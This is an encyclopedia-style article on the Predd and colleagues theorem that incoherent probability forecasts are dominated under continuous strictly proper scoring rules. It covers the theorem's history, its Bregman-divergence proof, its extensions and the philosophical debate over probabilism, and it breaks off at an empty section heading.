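# The theorem of Predd and colleagues that incoherent forecasts are dominated under proper scoring rules

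## What the theorem says and where it came from

The theorem of Predd and colleagues is a result in probability theory about two faults that a set of probability estimates can have. The estimates may contradict one another, as when someone rates heavy rain tomorrow likelier than rain of any kind. Or another set of estimates may be certain to score better, whatever happens, under a given method of scoring forecasts. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2009), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for a broad family of scoring methods a set of estimates has one fault exactly when it has the other. The six authors worked in electrical engineering, physics, mathematics and psychology, and their paper appeared in an engineering journal, *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*. Philosophers have since used the theorem in arguments about rational belief, and forecasting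 researchers have used it to justify repairing inconsistent estimates.

### Forecasts, penalties and sincerity

In a preprint of the same title, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) introduce the ideas through two events, E and F, where E cannot happen unless F does, as with heavy rain and rain. Suppose a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.6 and F a probability of 0.9. The pair (0.6, 0.9) is a *forecast*, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each event in a fixed finite list. Since E never happens without F, only three cases are possible. Each case has a *truth pattern*, which uses 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not: (1, 1) if both happen, (0, 1) if only F does, and (0, 0) if neither does.

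A forecast is *coherent* if a single probability measure would produce all of its numbers. The forecast (0.6, 0.9) is coherent because it results from assigning probability 0.6 to both events happening, 0.3 to F alone and 0.1 to neither. The forecast (0.95, 0.55) is *incoherent* because F alone would need a probability of −0.4. With these two events, coherence only requires that the number for E not exceed the number for F. For any list of events, the *coherent set* consists of all weighted averages of the truth patterns, which is their convex hull. Here it is a triangle with the three patterns at its corners.

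Coherence concerns only how the stated probabilities relate to one another. A *scoring rule* compares them with the facts by assigning a penalty to each probability once it is known whether the event happened. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If F happens and E does not, the forecast (0.6, 0.9) receives a penalty of 0.36 for E and 0.01 for F, a total of 0.37.

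Squaring the error gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. Suppose the forecaster believes that E has probability 0.6. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24, while announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is p and announces x has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p) + (x − p)², so announcing anything other than p increases the expected penalty.

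Using the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as the penalty does not encourage honesty. A forecaster who believes E has probability 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 from announcing 0.6, but 0.47 from announcing 0.65. The expected penalty keeps falling as the announced probability rises, reaching its minimum of 0.4 when the forecaster announces 1.

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only stating one's actual probability minimises one's expected penalty. Let s(1, x) be the penalty on a stated probability x when the event happens, and s(0, x) the penalty when it does not. The rule is strictly proper if, for every p from 0 to 1, p·s(1, x) + (1 − p)·s(0, x) has its only minimum at x = p. Predd and colleagues call such a rule "proper" and include continuity in the definition. The Brier score and the *log score* are both strictly proper. The log score is minus the natural logarithm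 of the probability given to what actually happened, and it punishes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does.

Now compare the two forecasts for E and F under the Brier score.

| What happens | Coherent forecast (0.6, 0.9) | Incoherent forecast (0.95, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Both E and F | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| F but not E | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Neither | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The coherent forecast has the lower total in every row. The margin is 0.035 in the first and last cases and 0.735 when F happens without E, a case whose probability would have to be negative under the incoherent forecast. We can therefore tell that (0.6, 0.9) will beat (0.95, 0.55) before the outcome is known and without knowing anything about the weather.

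One forecast *strongly dominates* another if its total penalty is lower in every possible case. It *weakly dominates* the other if its total penalty is never higher, even if the two totals are equal in every case.

### The statement and its assumptions

Fix a finite list of events and a continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, and let the total penalty of a forecast be the sum of its penalties for the separate events. The theorem then has two parts:

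- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast weakly dominates it.
- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast strongly dominates it.

Any change to a coherent forecast, however small, raises the total penalty in at least one possible case. An incoherent forecast has a rival that gets a lower total penalty in every case and is not itself dominated. Predd and colleagues note in a corollary that if a forecast has even one distinct rival that never does worse, it also has a coherent rival that always does better.

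A coherent forecast can still do worse than an incoherent one. The coherent forecast (0.5, 0.5) has a Brier penalty of exactly 0.5 in all three cases, while the incoherent (0.95, 0.55) has a penalty of only 0.205 if both E and F happen. The theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast does better than (0.95, 0.55) in every case, but (0.5, 0.5) is not one that does. Which of two coherent forecasts does better depends on what happens. For example, (0.6, 0.9) has a lower penalty than (0.5, 0.5) if F happens and a much higher one if F does not.

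The theorem assumes a finite list of events and a scoring rule that is strictly proper and continuous. The space of possibilities behind the events may be infinite, because n events can produce at most 2ⁿ truth patterns, and the penalty for a given forecast depends only on which pattern occurs. Continuity means that the penalty never jumps as the stated probability changes. A continuous rule may still impose an infinite penalty, as the log score does, but only when an event given probability 0 happens or an event given probability 1 does not.

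The total score must also be *additive*, meaning that it is the sum of the scores for each event. The scoring rule can differ between events, so the theorem still holds if a forecaster faces the Brier score on rain and the log score on heavy rain. *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) recounts how later mathematicians removed the additivity requirement but kept continuity.

The theorem applies to a scoring rule chosen in advance, and the dominating forecast may depend on that choice. For example, under the Brier score the coherent forecast (0.56, 0.92) strongly dominates (0.95, 0.55), with total penalties of 0.2, 0.32 and 1.16 in the three cases. It does not dominate under the log score, because if both events happen its penalty is about 0.663, while the incoherent forecast's is about 0.649. Other coherent forecasts dominate (0.95, 0.55) under the log score, and (0.6, 0.9) does so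 under both rules. But the theorem does not guarantee that an incoherent forecast has a single coherent replacement that dominates it under every strictly proper rule.

### From de Finetti to 2009

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued for coherence in two ways, first through betting. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that loses them money whatever happens. Someone who holds the forecast (0.95, 0.55) would buy a ticket for 95 cents that pays a dollar if E happens, and sell one for 55 cents that pays a dollar if F happens. Since F happens whenever E does, this person loses at least 40 cents in every case.

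De Finetti used the word "coherent" in 1937 for degrees of belief that no such set of bets can exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that these are the degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. One theorem shows that anyone whose degrees of belief violate those laws is open to a sure loss. Its converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, shows that obeying the laws prevents such a loss. The 2009 theorem has the same two parts, with penalties in place of bets.

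De Finetti came to distrust the betting set-up. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009), in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, he worried because the opponent decides which bets to make and on which side. A person naming prices might adjust them to what they expect the opponent to think, and the prices would then no longer reveal the person's own beliefs. A penalty that depends only on the forecast and the facts needs no opponent. So in his *Theory of Probability* (1974), de Finetti also used the squared-error penalty to define a forecast as coherent if no other forecast strongly dominates it. He showed that the two definitions agree for probabilities of events.

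His reasoning was geometric. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the truth pattern that occurs, and an incoherent forecast lies outside the coherent set. Moving it to the nearest point of that set brings it closer to every truth pattern. The 2009 theorem was therefore already in print for the Brier score in 1974. By 1998, the philosopher James Joyce had based an argument about rational belief on domination.

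The remaining task was to show that the result did not depend on squaring the errors. In 1971 the American statistician Leonard Savage studied strictly proper rules as a class and tied them to convex functions, those whose graphs curve upwards. A sincere forecaster expects a certain penalty at each probability p, which for the Brier score is p(1 − p). Reversing the sign of this penalty gives a strictly convex curve, from which one can rebuild the whole scoring rule. According to Schervish and colleagues, however, Savage gave little detail on whether these other rules separate coherent from incoherent forecasts in the same way as the Brier score.

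In 1982 the British statistician Dennis Lindley studied a still wider class of scores, which did not have to be proper. He showed that the numbers in an undominated forecast need not be probabilities, but that a formula derived from the score turns them into probabilities. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, restate the result with its limits. A forecast can avoid domination only if its transformed numbers are coherent. That coherence is enough when the transformation is increasing, so that higher stated numbers become higher probabilities.

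For example, under a scoring rule that uses the squared error when an event happens and twice the squared error when it does not, a forecaster who gives the event a probability of one half minimizes the expected penalty by announcing one third. Lindley's transformation, which here turns x into 2x/(1 + x), converts one third back into one half. If the forecaster announces one third for both the event and its opposite, the forecast is incoherent because the numbers add up to two thirds. But its total penalty is about 0.667 whatever happens, lower than the 0.75 for the coherent forecast of one half for each. This does not contradict the 2009 theorem, because the rule is not proper. It does support the complaint by Predd and colleagues that the transformation obscures the meaning of Lindley's theorem, which identifies numbers that encode probabilities but does not show that a forecaster's stated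 numbers should themselves be probabilities.

For a smooth proper rule, the formula leaves every number unchanged, as Robert Nau, then at Berkeley, had already pointed out. In *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* (1981), Nau built on Lindley's argument, which was in circulation by 1980. He proved that, under any smooth score with an increasing transformation, a forecast escapes strong domination exactly when its transformed numbers are coherent. If the score is also proper, this means that the forecast itself is coherent. Nau allowed a separate rule for each event and included conditional probabilities, so by 1981 a version of the equivalence existed for a large family of proper rules. However, it required the penalties to have continuous derivatives, and its proof beat an incoherent forecast by adjusting the numbers slightly, which could leave them incoherent.

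In their 2007 preprint, Predd and colleagues wrote that the theorem "appears to be new", though closely related to earlier results. In the abstract published in 2009, they wrote that it "recapitulates insights achieved by other investigators" and clarifies how coherence and proper scoring rules relate to Bregman divergence. Given this history, the two descriptions differ less than they seem to. The published wording is fairer about the central idea, which was de Finetti's. Predd and colleagues contributed a short, self-contained proof that covers every continuous strictly proper rule, needs no transformation, and always produces a dominating forecast that is itself coherent.

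Predd and colleagues reached this result by joining two lines of work that, as far as they knew, nobody had connected. A *Bregman divergence*, introduced by Lev Bregman in 1967, uses a strictly convex function to measure how far one point is from another. Squared distance is an example. Savage's convex functions give a divergence for each proper rule, and that divergence can replace ordinary distance in de Finetti's geometry.

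Schervish and colleagues credit this extension of the geometric argument to Predd's group. Their own paper, also from 2009, reaches many of the same results through statistical decision theory, treating each forecast as a move in a game against nature. Their treatment is more general because it also covers conditional forecasts and discontinuous rules. Predd and colleagues had left the question of discontinuous rules open. Under such rules, there may be no coherent forecast that even weakly dominates a given incoherent one.

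## The proof and the assumptions it needs

The proof by Predd and colleagues follows de Finetti's geometric argument, with a Bregman divergence in place of squared distance.

### From a scoring rule to a distance

The first step is to show that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the truth patterns. Call the patterns v₁, …, vₖ, and suppose a probability measure gives them probabilities a₁, …, aₖ. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the patterns that have a 1 in that event's position, so the whole forecast is a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ. Conversely, any non-negative weights that sum to 1 define a probability measure whose forecast is the corresponding weighted average.

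The next step uses Savage's convex function

φ(x) = −x·s(1, x) − (1 − x)·s(0, x),

which is minus the penalty that a sincere forecaster with probability x expects. For the Brier score this is x² − x, and for the log score it is x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x). Now fix an announcement x and let the forecaster's real probability p vary. The expected penalty p·s(1, x) + (1 − p)·s(0, x) is a straight line in p. Because the rule is strictly proper, this line meets the sincere forecaster's expected penalty at p = x and lies above it everywhere else. With the signs reversed, the line touches φ from below at a single point, which makes φ strictly convex. Continuity of the rule means that φ has no corners, so the line is its tangent at x. The tangent's heights at p = 1 and p = 0 are −s(1, x) and −s(0, x), and therefore

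s(i, x) = −φ(x) − φ′(x)(i − x),

where i is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The Bregman divergence of φ is d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x). This is the height of the curve at y above its tangent at x, so it is positive unless y equals x. Comparing this formula with the one for s gives s(i, x) = d(i, x) − φ(i). The term −φ(i) is the penalty for a perfect forecast, which is zero under both the Brier and the log score. Let D(v, f) be the sum of the divergences over all events. The total penalty of a forecast f when the truth pattern is v equals D(v, f) plus a term that does not depend on f. One forecast therefore has a lower total penalty than another in a given case exactly when its divergence from that case's truth pattern is smaller. For the Brier score, D is squared distance.

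### Projection and the guaranteed gain

Let f be an incoherent forecast and let g be its *projection*, the coherent forecast that minimises D(g, f). A minimiser exists because the divergence is continuous and the coherent set is closed and bounded, and strict convexity makes it unique.

Take any other coherent forecast y and move from g a small fraction of the way towards it. The coherent set is convex, so the new point is still coherent and cannot have a smaller divergence from f than g has. The rate of change at g is therefore not negative. Writing Φ for the sum of the φ terms and ∇Φ for its list of slopes, this condition is

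(∇Φ(g) − ∇Φ(f)) · (y − g) ≥ 0.

Expanding the definitions shows that the left-hand side equals D(y, f) − D(g, f) − D(y, g). It follows that

D(y, g) ≤ D(y, f) − D(g, f).

Every truth pattern is a coherent forecast, so the inequality holds with any of them in place of y. The projection's total penalty is therefore lower than the original's by at least D(g, f) in every possible case, and D(g, f) is positive because f is incoherent. The proof thus gives a minimum size for the improvement, which the theorem does not state.

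The other half of the theorem has a shorter proof. Suppose f is coherent and a rival h never does worse, so that D(v, h) − D(v, f) is at most zero for every truth pattern v. The term Φ(v) cancels, leaving a difference that is linear in v. The inequality therefore extends to every weighted average of truth patterns, including f. This gives D(f, h) ≤ D(f, f) = 0, which is possible only if h = f.

The proof needs an extra step for rules with infinite penalties, because the slope of φ becomes infinite at 0 or 1. Predd and colleagues show that the projection argument still works for the log score if the forecast avoids those two values. Suppose instead that someone gives heavy rain (E) probability 1 and rain (F) probability 0.5. If E happens, F must happen too, so (1, 1) does better in that case. But it does no better if E fails, because both forecasts then receive an infinite penalty. Mixing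 (1, 1) with a 10% share of the average of the other two truth patterns gives (0.9, 0.95). Its penalty is 0.157 if both events happen, against 0.693 for the original forecast, and is finite in the other cases. The general proof repeats this step by induction on the number of events.

### Two projections of one forecast

For the incoherent forecast (0.95, 0.55), the Brier projection is (0.75, 0.75). The guaranteed gain is the squared distance between them, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

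The log projection averages the log-odds instead of the probabilities. The odds are 19 to 1 for E and 11 to 9 for F. Their geometric mean is about 4.82 to 1, which gives both events a probability of about 0.828. The guaranteed gain is about 0.272 in log-score units.

| Scoring rule and outcome | Original (0.95, 0.55) | Brier projection (0.75, 0.75) | Log projection (0.828, 0.828) |
|---|---|---|---|
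| Brier, both happen | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| Brier, F but not E | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.715 |
| Brier, neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.372 |
| Log, both happen | 0.649 | 0.575 | 0.377 |
| Log, F but not E | 3.594 | 1.674 | 1.950 |
| Log, neither | 3.794 | 2.773 | 3.522 |

Under its own rule, each projection gains exactly the guaranteed amount if both events happen or neither does, and more if only F happens. The Brier projection also dominates the original under the log score, but the log projection does not dominate the original under the Brier score, because it does worse than the original when neither event happens.

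### Why no replacement works under every rule

No single forecast strongly dominates (0.95, 0.55) under every strictly proper rule. This follows from Mark Schervish's 1989 method of breaking scoring rules into simple decisions.

Suppose someone prepares for an event only if its stated probability exceeds a threshold c. They lose c if they prepare and the event does not happen, and 1 − c if they do not prepare and it does. Subject to technical conditions, every proper rule is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives threshold c a weight proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)). This weight is larger near 0 and 1, which is why the log projection stays closer to 0.95. Schervish and colleagues add that a rule is strictly proper if and only if every interval of thresholds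 has some weight. That weight can be tiny, so a strictly proper, continuous rule can put almost all its weight around one threshold.

If the threshold c is between 0.55 and 0.95, someone relying on the forecast (0.95, 0.55) prepares for E but not for F. They lose 1 − c if both events happen and c if neither does. Someone who prepared for both would lose 2c if neither happened, and someone who prepared for neither would lose 2(1 − c) if both did. A rival forecast that never does worse must therefore have exactly one number above c. For this to hold for every c in the range, one of its numbers must be at least 0.95 and the other at most 0.55.

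At thresholds below 0.55, the original forecast leads to preparing for both events, which incurs no loss if both happen. The rival forecast can match this only if both of its numbers are at least 0.55. At thresholds above 0.95, the original leads to no preparation, which incurs no loss if neither event happens, so both of the rival's numbers must be at most 0.95. The only candidates left are the original forecast and the swap, (0.55, 0.95). Any other forecast does worse in some case across a range of thresholds, so it also does worse in that case under a strictly proper rule concentrated within that range.

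The swap is coherent and does better if F happens without E. If both events happen or neither does, its total penalty equals the original's under any rule that treats the two events alike, so it weakly dominates the original under all such rules but strongly dominates it under none. Even weak domination fails if the rules may differ between events. For example, if the Brier penalty for F is counted ten times and neither event happens, the swap's total penalty is about 9.33, against 3.93 for the original.

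*Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) uses the same reduction to thresholds to test whether one forecaster beats another under every score in a family. But *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) observes that proper rules commonly rank forecasts differently, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to the others.

### Penalties that are not sums

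The proof uses additivity to build the divergence event by event. Pettigrew (2021), in *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity*, set out to remove this assumption. He considers forecasts that cover every proposition, meaning every subset of a finite set of possible worlds. Strict propriety now applies to whole forecasts, so each coherent forecast must have a lower expected total penalty, calculated with its own probabilities, than any other forecast, coherent or not.

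This condition excludes a familiar version of the log score that depends only on the probability given to the actual world. Under that version, a forecaster could avoid any penalty by giving every world probability 1. Pettigrew gives the "logsumexp" score, which combines all the stated numbers inside a single logarithm, as an example of a rule that qualifies without being additive.

Without additivity, there may be no Bregman divergence between arbitrary forecasts. Pettigrew instead measures how much worse a forecast c is expected to do than a coherent forecast p, by calculating the expected penalty of each under p and subtracting p's from c's. The plan is to find the p that minimises this difference and argue as before.

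The theorem is true, but Nielsen (2021), in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, found several errors in Pettigrew's proof. Pettigrew inferred that a minimum exists because the difference is strictly convex in p and the coherent set is closed and convex. But strict convexity shows only that there is at most one minimum. For example, the function that equals (x − 1)² for x below 1, and 1 at x = 1, is strictly convex on the interval from 0 to 1 but has no minimum. The difference also need not be strictly convex or continuous when penalties can be infinite. Nielsen suspects that the error came from a compressed sentence in the 2009 paper, where the inference is harmless because the divergence is continuous.

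Nielsen's repair uses a weaker property, lower semicontinuity, which allows a function to jump down at a limit point but not up. This guarantees a minimum on the coherent set. The resulting proof also weakens the assumptions by requiring continuity only among coherent forecasts and replacing strict propriety with what Nielsen calls quasi-strict propriety. Under this condition, when expected scores are calculated from a coherent forecast's own probabilities, another coherent forecast may do equally well, but every incoherent one must do worse.

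Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, found a different proof at about the same time. Each forecast is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its penalties in the possible worlds, and z is the point for an incoherent forecast. Suppose that no mixture of the coherent forecasts' points lies below z, meaning lower in every coordinate. Then a flat surface separates those mixtures from the region below z, and its direction gives a probability for each world. Under these probabilities, the incoherent forecast's expected penalty is no higher than any coherent forecast's, which contradicts strict propriety. So some mixture lies below z. By continuity, a single coherent forecast does at least as well as that mixture in every world.

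### Rules with jumps

Predd and colleagues could not extend their proof to discontinuous rules because a jump in the penalty puts a corner in φ, and the projection inequality generally needs a smooth function. Schervish and colleagues give a discontinuous, strictly proper rule for which the theorem itself fails. The rule adds 0.5 to the Brier score when the forecast is on the wrong side of one half, and it counts a forecast of exactly one half as a prediction that the event will not happen.

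Under this rule, a forecast that gives an event probability 0.6 and its opposite 0.7 has a total penalty of 1.15 if the event happens and 0.95 if it does not. The coherent forecast of one half for each has a penalty of 1 in both cases, so it does worse if the event does not happen. Every other coherent forecast has a penalty above 1.5 in one of the two cases. No coherent forecast therefore dominates (0.6, 0.7), even weakly, but the incoherent forecast (0.55, 0.65) strongly dominates it, with penalties of 1.125 and 0.925.

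If the forecaster may choose a forecast at random and receives the average penalty, something coherent again dominates the incoherent forecast. Announcing (0.51, 0.49) with probability 0.4 and (0.49, 0.51) with probability 0.6 gives an average penalty of about 1.104 if the event happens and 0.896 if it does not. Schervish and colleagues prove that, when randomised forecasts are allowed, a forecast is incoherent exactly when some alternative strongly dominates it, provided the penalty does not jump as the forecast reaches certainty in the correct outcome.

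They also show why that proviso matters. Suppose the Brier score is used for an event and a different rule for its opposite. If the opposite does not happen, the second rule gives no penalty for a probability of 0 but a penalty of more than 1 for any positive probability. Someone who gives the event a probability of one half and its opposite 0 receives a total penalty of 0.25 if the event happens and an infinite penalty if it does not. Any strategy that avoids the infinite penalty must always give the opposite a positive probability, so its penalty is more than 1 if the event happens. Therefore no strategy, even a randomised one, strongly dominates this incoherent forecast.

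Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, identifies exactly how much continuity the theorem needs. For a rule with finite penalties, the condition concerns the part of the edge of the set of mixtures that faces towards lower penalties in every world. Coherent forecasts must have penalties arbitrarily close to each point on that part of the edge. In the example with the surcharge, it includes the straight line from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5), but the only coherent forecast on the line is at (1, 1). The incoherent forecast at (1.15, 0.95) has slightly higher penalties in both worlds than some of the other mixtures on the line, and randomising works because it can achieve those mixtures.

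If penalties can be infinite, Pruss also requires that expected penalties do not jump as coherent forecasts with finite penalties approach one with an infinite penalty. When these conditions fail, one can assign penalties to incoherent forecasts that preserve quasi-strict propriety but leave some of those forecasts undominated. Some discontinuous rules satisfy the conditions. For example, one can start with a continuous rule that has only finite penalties and raise the penalty, even to infinity, whenever a coherent forecast gave probability 0 to the actual world.

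Strict propriety is harder to relax. If a continuous rule is proper but lets several forecasts tie for the lowest expected penalty, Predd and colleagues can still find, for any incoherent forecast, a coherent one that weakly dominates it. Strong domination may fail, however, as it does under a rule that gives every forecast a penalty of zero.

### Infinitely many events

An inconsistency in an infinite list always appears in some finite part of it. Repairing only that part lowers the total penalty wherever it was finite, but the new numbers may conflict with the rest of the list. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (Kelley, 2020) proves that a fully coherent replacement exists for any countably infinite list, meaning one whose events can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. The result covers weighted sums of a bounded Bregman divergence, including the Brier score. The replacement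 strongly dominates the original if the original's penalty is finite in every case, and weakly dominates it otherwise.

However, coherence no longer guarantees that a forecast is undominated. Suppose the unknown is a whole number, and someone gives the event "at least N" probability 1/√(N + 1) for every N from 0 upwards. These probabilities are coherent, but whatever the true number is, the Brier total includes the sum of 1/(N + 1) over all larger N, which is infinite. A forecaster who is certain that the number is 7 gets only finitely many events wrong and so has a finite total, which means this forecast strongly dominates the first. Kelley also reports a result by Walsh that both halves of the theorem hold for the Brier score if the events are given weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which keep every total finite.

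Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, showed that countably many coherent forecasts remain undominated if the forecaster expects a finite total error and a finite total penalty, and the scoring rules do not concentrate too heavily on small intervals. Their result allows undominated forecasts to lead to bets that lose money for sure. De Finetti allowed probabilities that add up over finitely many exclusive events but not over infinitely many, so a forecaster may give every whole number probability 0 while being certain that one of them will occur. If the forecaster gives away a ticket on each number that pays a dollar if that number occurs, they are sure to lose a dollar. Yet no rival forecast dominates theirs under the Brier score. Their total penalty is always 1, while a rival with probabilities qᵢ has a total penalty of 1 − 2qᵢ + Σq² when number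 i occurs. This exceeds 1 for all large enough i, because qᵢ must shrink towards 0 if the sum is finite.

Without this protection, conditional forecasts can be dominated. Schervish and colleagues describe an event that has probability 0.5, but probability 1 given each member of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must hold. The Brier total counts the unconditional forecast and the one conditional forecast whose condition holds, so it is 0.25 if the event happens and 1.25 if it does not. Replacing every forecast with 0.75 lowers both totals by 0.125.

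Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, points out that no strictly proper rule exists if the forecast must cover every subset of an infinite set of worlds. There are more coherent forecasts than ways of assigning a penalty to each world, so any rule must give some pair of different coherent forecasts the same penalties in every world. Nielsen recovers both halves of the theorem from quasi-strict propriety, continuity among coherent forecasts, and a finite upper limit on each coherent forecast's penalties. In this version, no rival can do at least as well as a coherent forecast in every world and better in some. Whether the domination result needs the upper limit remains open. The conditions also admit rules that barely measure accuracy, such as one that gives a penalty of 0 to every coherent forecast and 1 to every incoherent one. Nielsen gives a less trivial example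 but describes the general problem of constructing such rules as difficult and not fully resolved.

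## The argument that rational beliefs are probabilities, and what it says of agents

Philosophers who use the theorem read its numbers differently. The stated probabilities become *credences*, a person's degrees of belief in a list of propositions, and the penalty becomes a measure of inaccuracy, or distance from the truth. Read this way, the theorem supports *probabilism*, the claim that rational credences obey the laws of probability:

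1. The inaccuracy of a person's credences is their total penalty under an additive, continuous, strictly proper scoring rule.
2. It is irrational to hold credences if some alternative strongly dominates them and nothing dominates that alternative.
3. Incoherent credences always have such an alternative, and coherent credences never do.
4. Therefore, rational credences are coherent.

The first two lines of the argument are philosophical claims, and the theorem supplies the third. The second line does not rule out every dominated option, because choosing a dominated option is not always a mistake. Suppose a player wins n dollars for naming the whole number n. Whatever number the player names, a larger one would have won more, so choosing a dominated option in this game is not a sign of a mistake.

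### What Joyce's first version lacked

James Joyce first argued this way in 1998, to show, without appealing to betting, what is wrong with incoherent beliefs. He set six conditions on measures of inaccuracy and proved that, under any measure that meets them, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case. He did not prove the converse, that coherent credences are never dominated in this way.

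Hájek argues in *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?* that if coherent credences were also dominated, domination would give no reason to prefer coherence. Under some measures of inaccuracy, coherent credences are dominated. Suppose a fair die is thrown and inaccuracy is the sum of the absolute errors. Whichever face comes up, a credence of 1/6 in each face gives a total of about 1.67, while a credence of 0 in every face gives a total of 1.

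For strictly proper rules, the first half of the 2009 theorem closes the gap in the argument by showing that no rival even weakly dominates a coherent forecast. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce cited the theorem from a manuscript and welcomed its guarantee that some coherent forecast dominates each incoherent one. By then Joyce had also accepted that critics of his 1998 conditions had a point, especially about a strong symmetry requirement.

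Pettigrew bases his *accuracy-first epistemology* on this form of argument, in an attempt to derive the rules of rational belief from the single aim of accuracy. Each argument combines a description of legitimate inaccuracy measures, a principle linking inaccuracy to rationality, and a mathematical theorem. Changing the linking principle yields a different rule. For example, the Principal Principle is the rule that people should match their credences to known objective chances. To derive it, Pettigrew keeps the three conditions on measures but counts credences as irrational if some alternative has lower expected inaccuracy under every possible assignment of chances. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used expected inaccuracy to defend conditionalization, the rule that people who learn something should adopt the credences they previously held conditional on it.

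### Does strict propriety assume the conclusion?

Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that the case for probabilism is circular. Statisticians designed strictly proper rules to draw out probabilities that people already held, so the rules favour probabilities. Other plausible measures don't, including most rules that raise each error to a power n. With three mutually exclusive outcomes, a person who gives each a credence of 1/3 would do better, whichever outcome occurs, with about 0.41 each if n is 3, and with 0.2 each if n is 1.5. Among these rules, only n = 2, the Brier score, favours credences that sum to 1.

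Norton adds that a strictly proper rule rewards people with incoherent credences for misreporting them. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.45 in an event and 0.45 in its opposite. If they weight the Brier penalties in the two cases by these credences, their best report is 0.5 for each. But the weights sum to 0.9, and Norton acknowledges that such a calculation does not give a proper expectation. If they instead take each proposition separately, with a weight of 0.45 on its being true and 0.55 on its being false, their best report is 0.45. An incoherent person has no single expected penalty, so this complaint is weaker than the general charge of circularity.

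Joyce's defence starts from cases where coherent credences are clearly right. Someone who knows that a three-sided die is fair should give each side a credence of 1/3. If a measure always counted credences of 0.41 each as more accurate, it would rule out 1/3 each whatever the evidence. Joyce therefore proposes that a measure should not exclude any set of coherent credences in advance, since for any such set someone could know that its numbers are the objective chances.

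Joyce gets from there to strict propriety by adding a requirement of *immodesty*, which is that a rational person should expect their own credences to be more accurate than any alternative. A person whose credences fail this test has reason, by their own estimate, to believe something else. Joyce compares the position to believing "X, but I don't believe X". If every coherent set of credences could be rational, and rational credences must be immodest, then the scoring rule must be strictly proper, meaning that each coherent set uniquely minimises the expected penalty calculated from it.

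Norton asks why only coherent credences should get this protection. In the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief functions, for example, a completely ignorant person gives zero belief to every outcome but is certain that one of them will occur. A supporter of that theory could equally demand a measure that does not exclude this state. Leitgeb and Pettigrew had similarly objected in 2010 that Joyce's condition gives probabilities a privileged status.

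Joyce's premise is weaker than probabilism, since it permits coherent credences without forbidding others. Joyce derives a dominance result from it without assuming strict propriety or additivity. The result concerns credences in mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must hold, and assumes that inaccuracy is finite and continuous, and falls whenever credences move towards the truth. If no coherent set of credences is weakly dominated, then every incoherent set is strongly dominated by some coherent one. This result challenges the view that coherence is merely optional. People who think that evidence sometimes requires incoherent credences can still reject the premise, and the theorem gives them no independent reason to accept it.

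Norton also objects to adding up inaccuracies. Five errors of 0.1 have the same total as four of 0.01 and one of 0.46, but they are not obviously equally bad. Pettigrew once defended addition by arguing that a person's credences are a collection of separate states, but the domination result holds without additivity.

### An improvement that depends on the rule

As the previous section showed, no single forecast strongly dominates (0.95, 0.55) under every strictly proper rule. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman argued that such cases leave incoherent people without clear advice, because someone unsure which rule measures inaccuracy cannot switch forecasts without risking a worse result under some rule.

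Joyce illustrates the objection with two theories of well-being. One ranks Sydney above Boston and Boston above Coober Pedy, a remote Australian town, while the other reverses the order. Both theories imply that a Bostonian would be better off somewhere in Australia, but they disagree about where, so neither move is clearly an improvement.

Joyce replies that it is still a defect to know, from the properties of reasonable measures alone, that something better is available. Coherent people are never in that position. Joyce also argues that the objection disappears if one measure is correct in each context, even if nobody knows which. The incoherent credences are defective under every candidate measure, so they are defective under the correct one. This second reply is stronger, but it adds the premise that each context has one correct measure.

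Joyce favours the Brier score for contexts where only accuracy matters. One reason comes from the economist Reinhard Selten, who held that a rule should penalise believing theory p when theory q is right as much as believing q when p is right. The log score fails this test. A credence of 0.9 in an event whose chance is 0.5 adds about 0.51 to the expected penalty, while a credence of 0.5 in an event whose chance is 0.9 adds only 0.37. The Brier score adds 0.16 in both cases. But Norton points out that one of the two numbers is the truth and the other an estimate of it. A scoring rule can work without treating them symmetrically.

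### Evidence against the improvement

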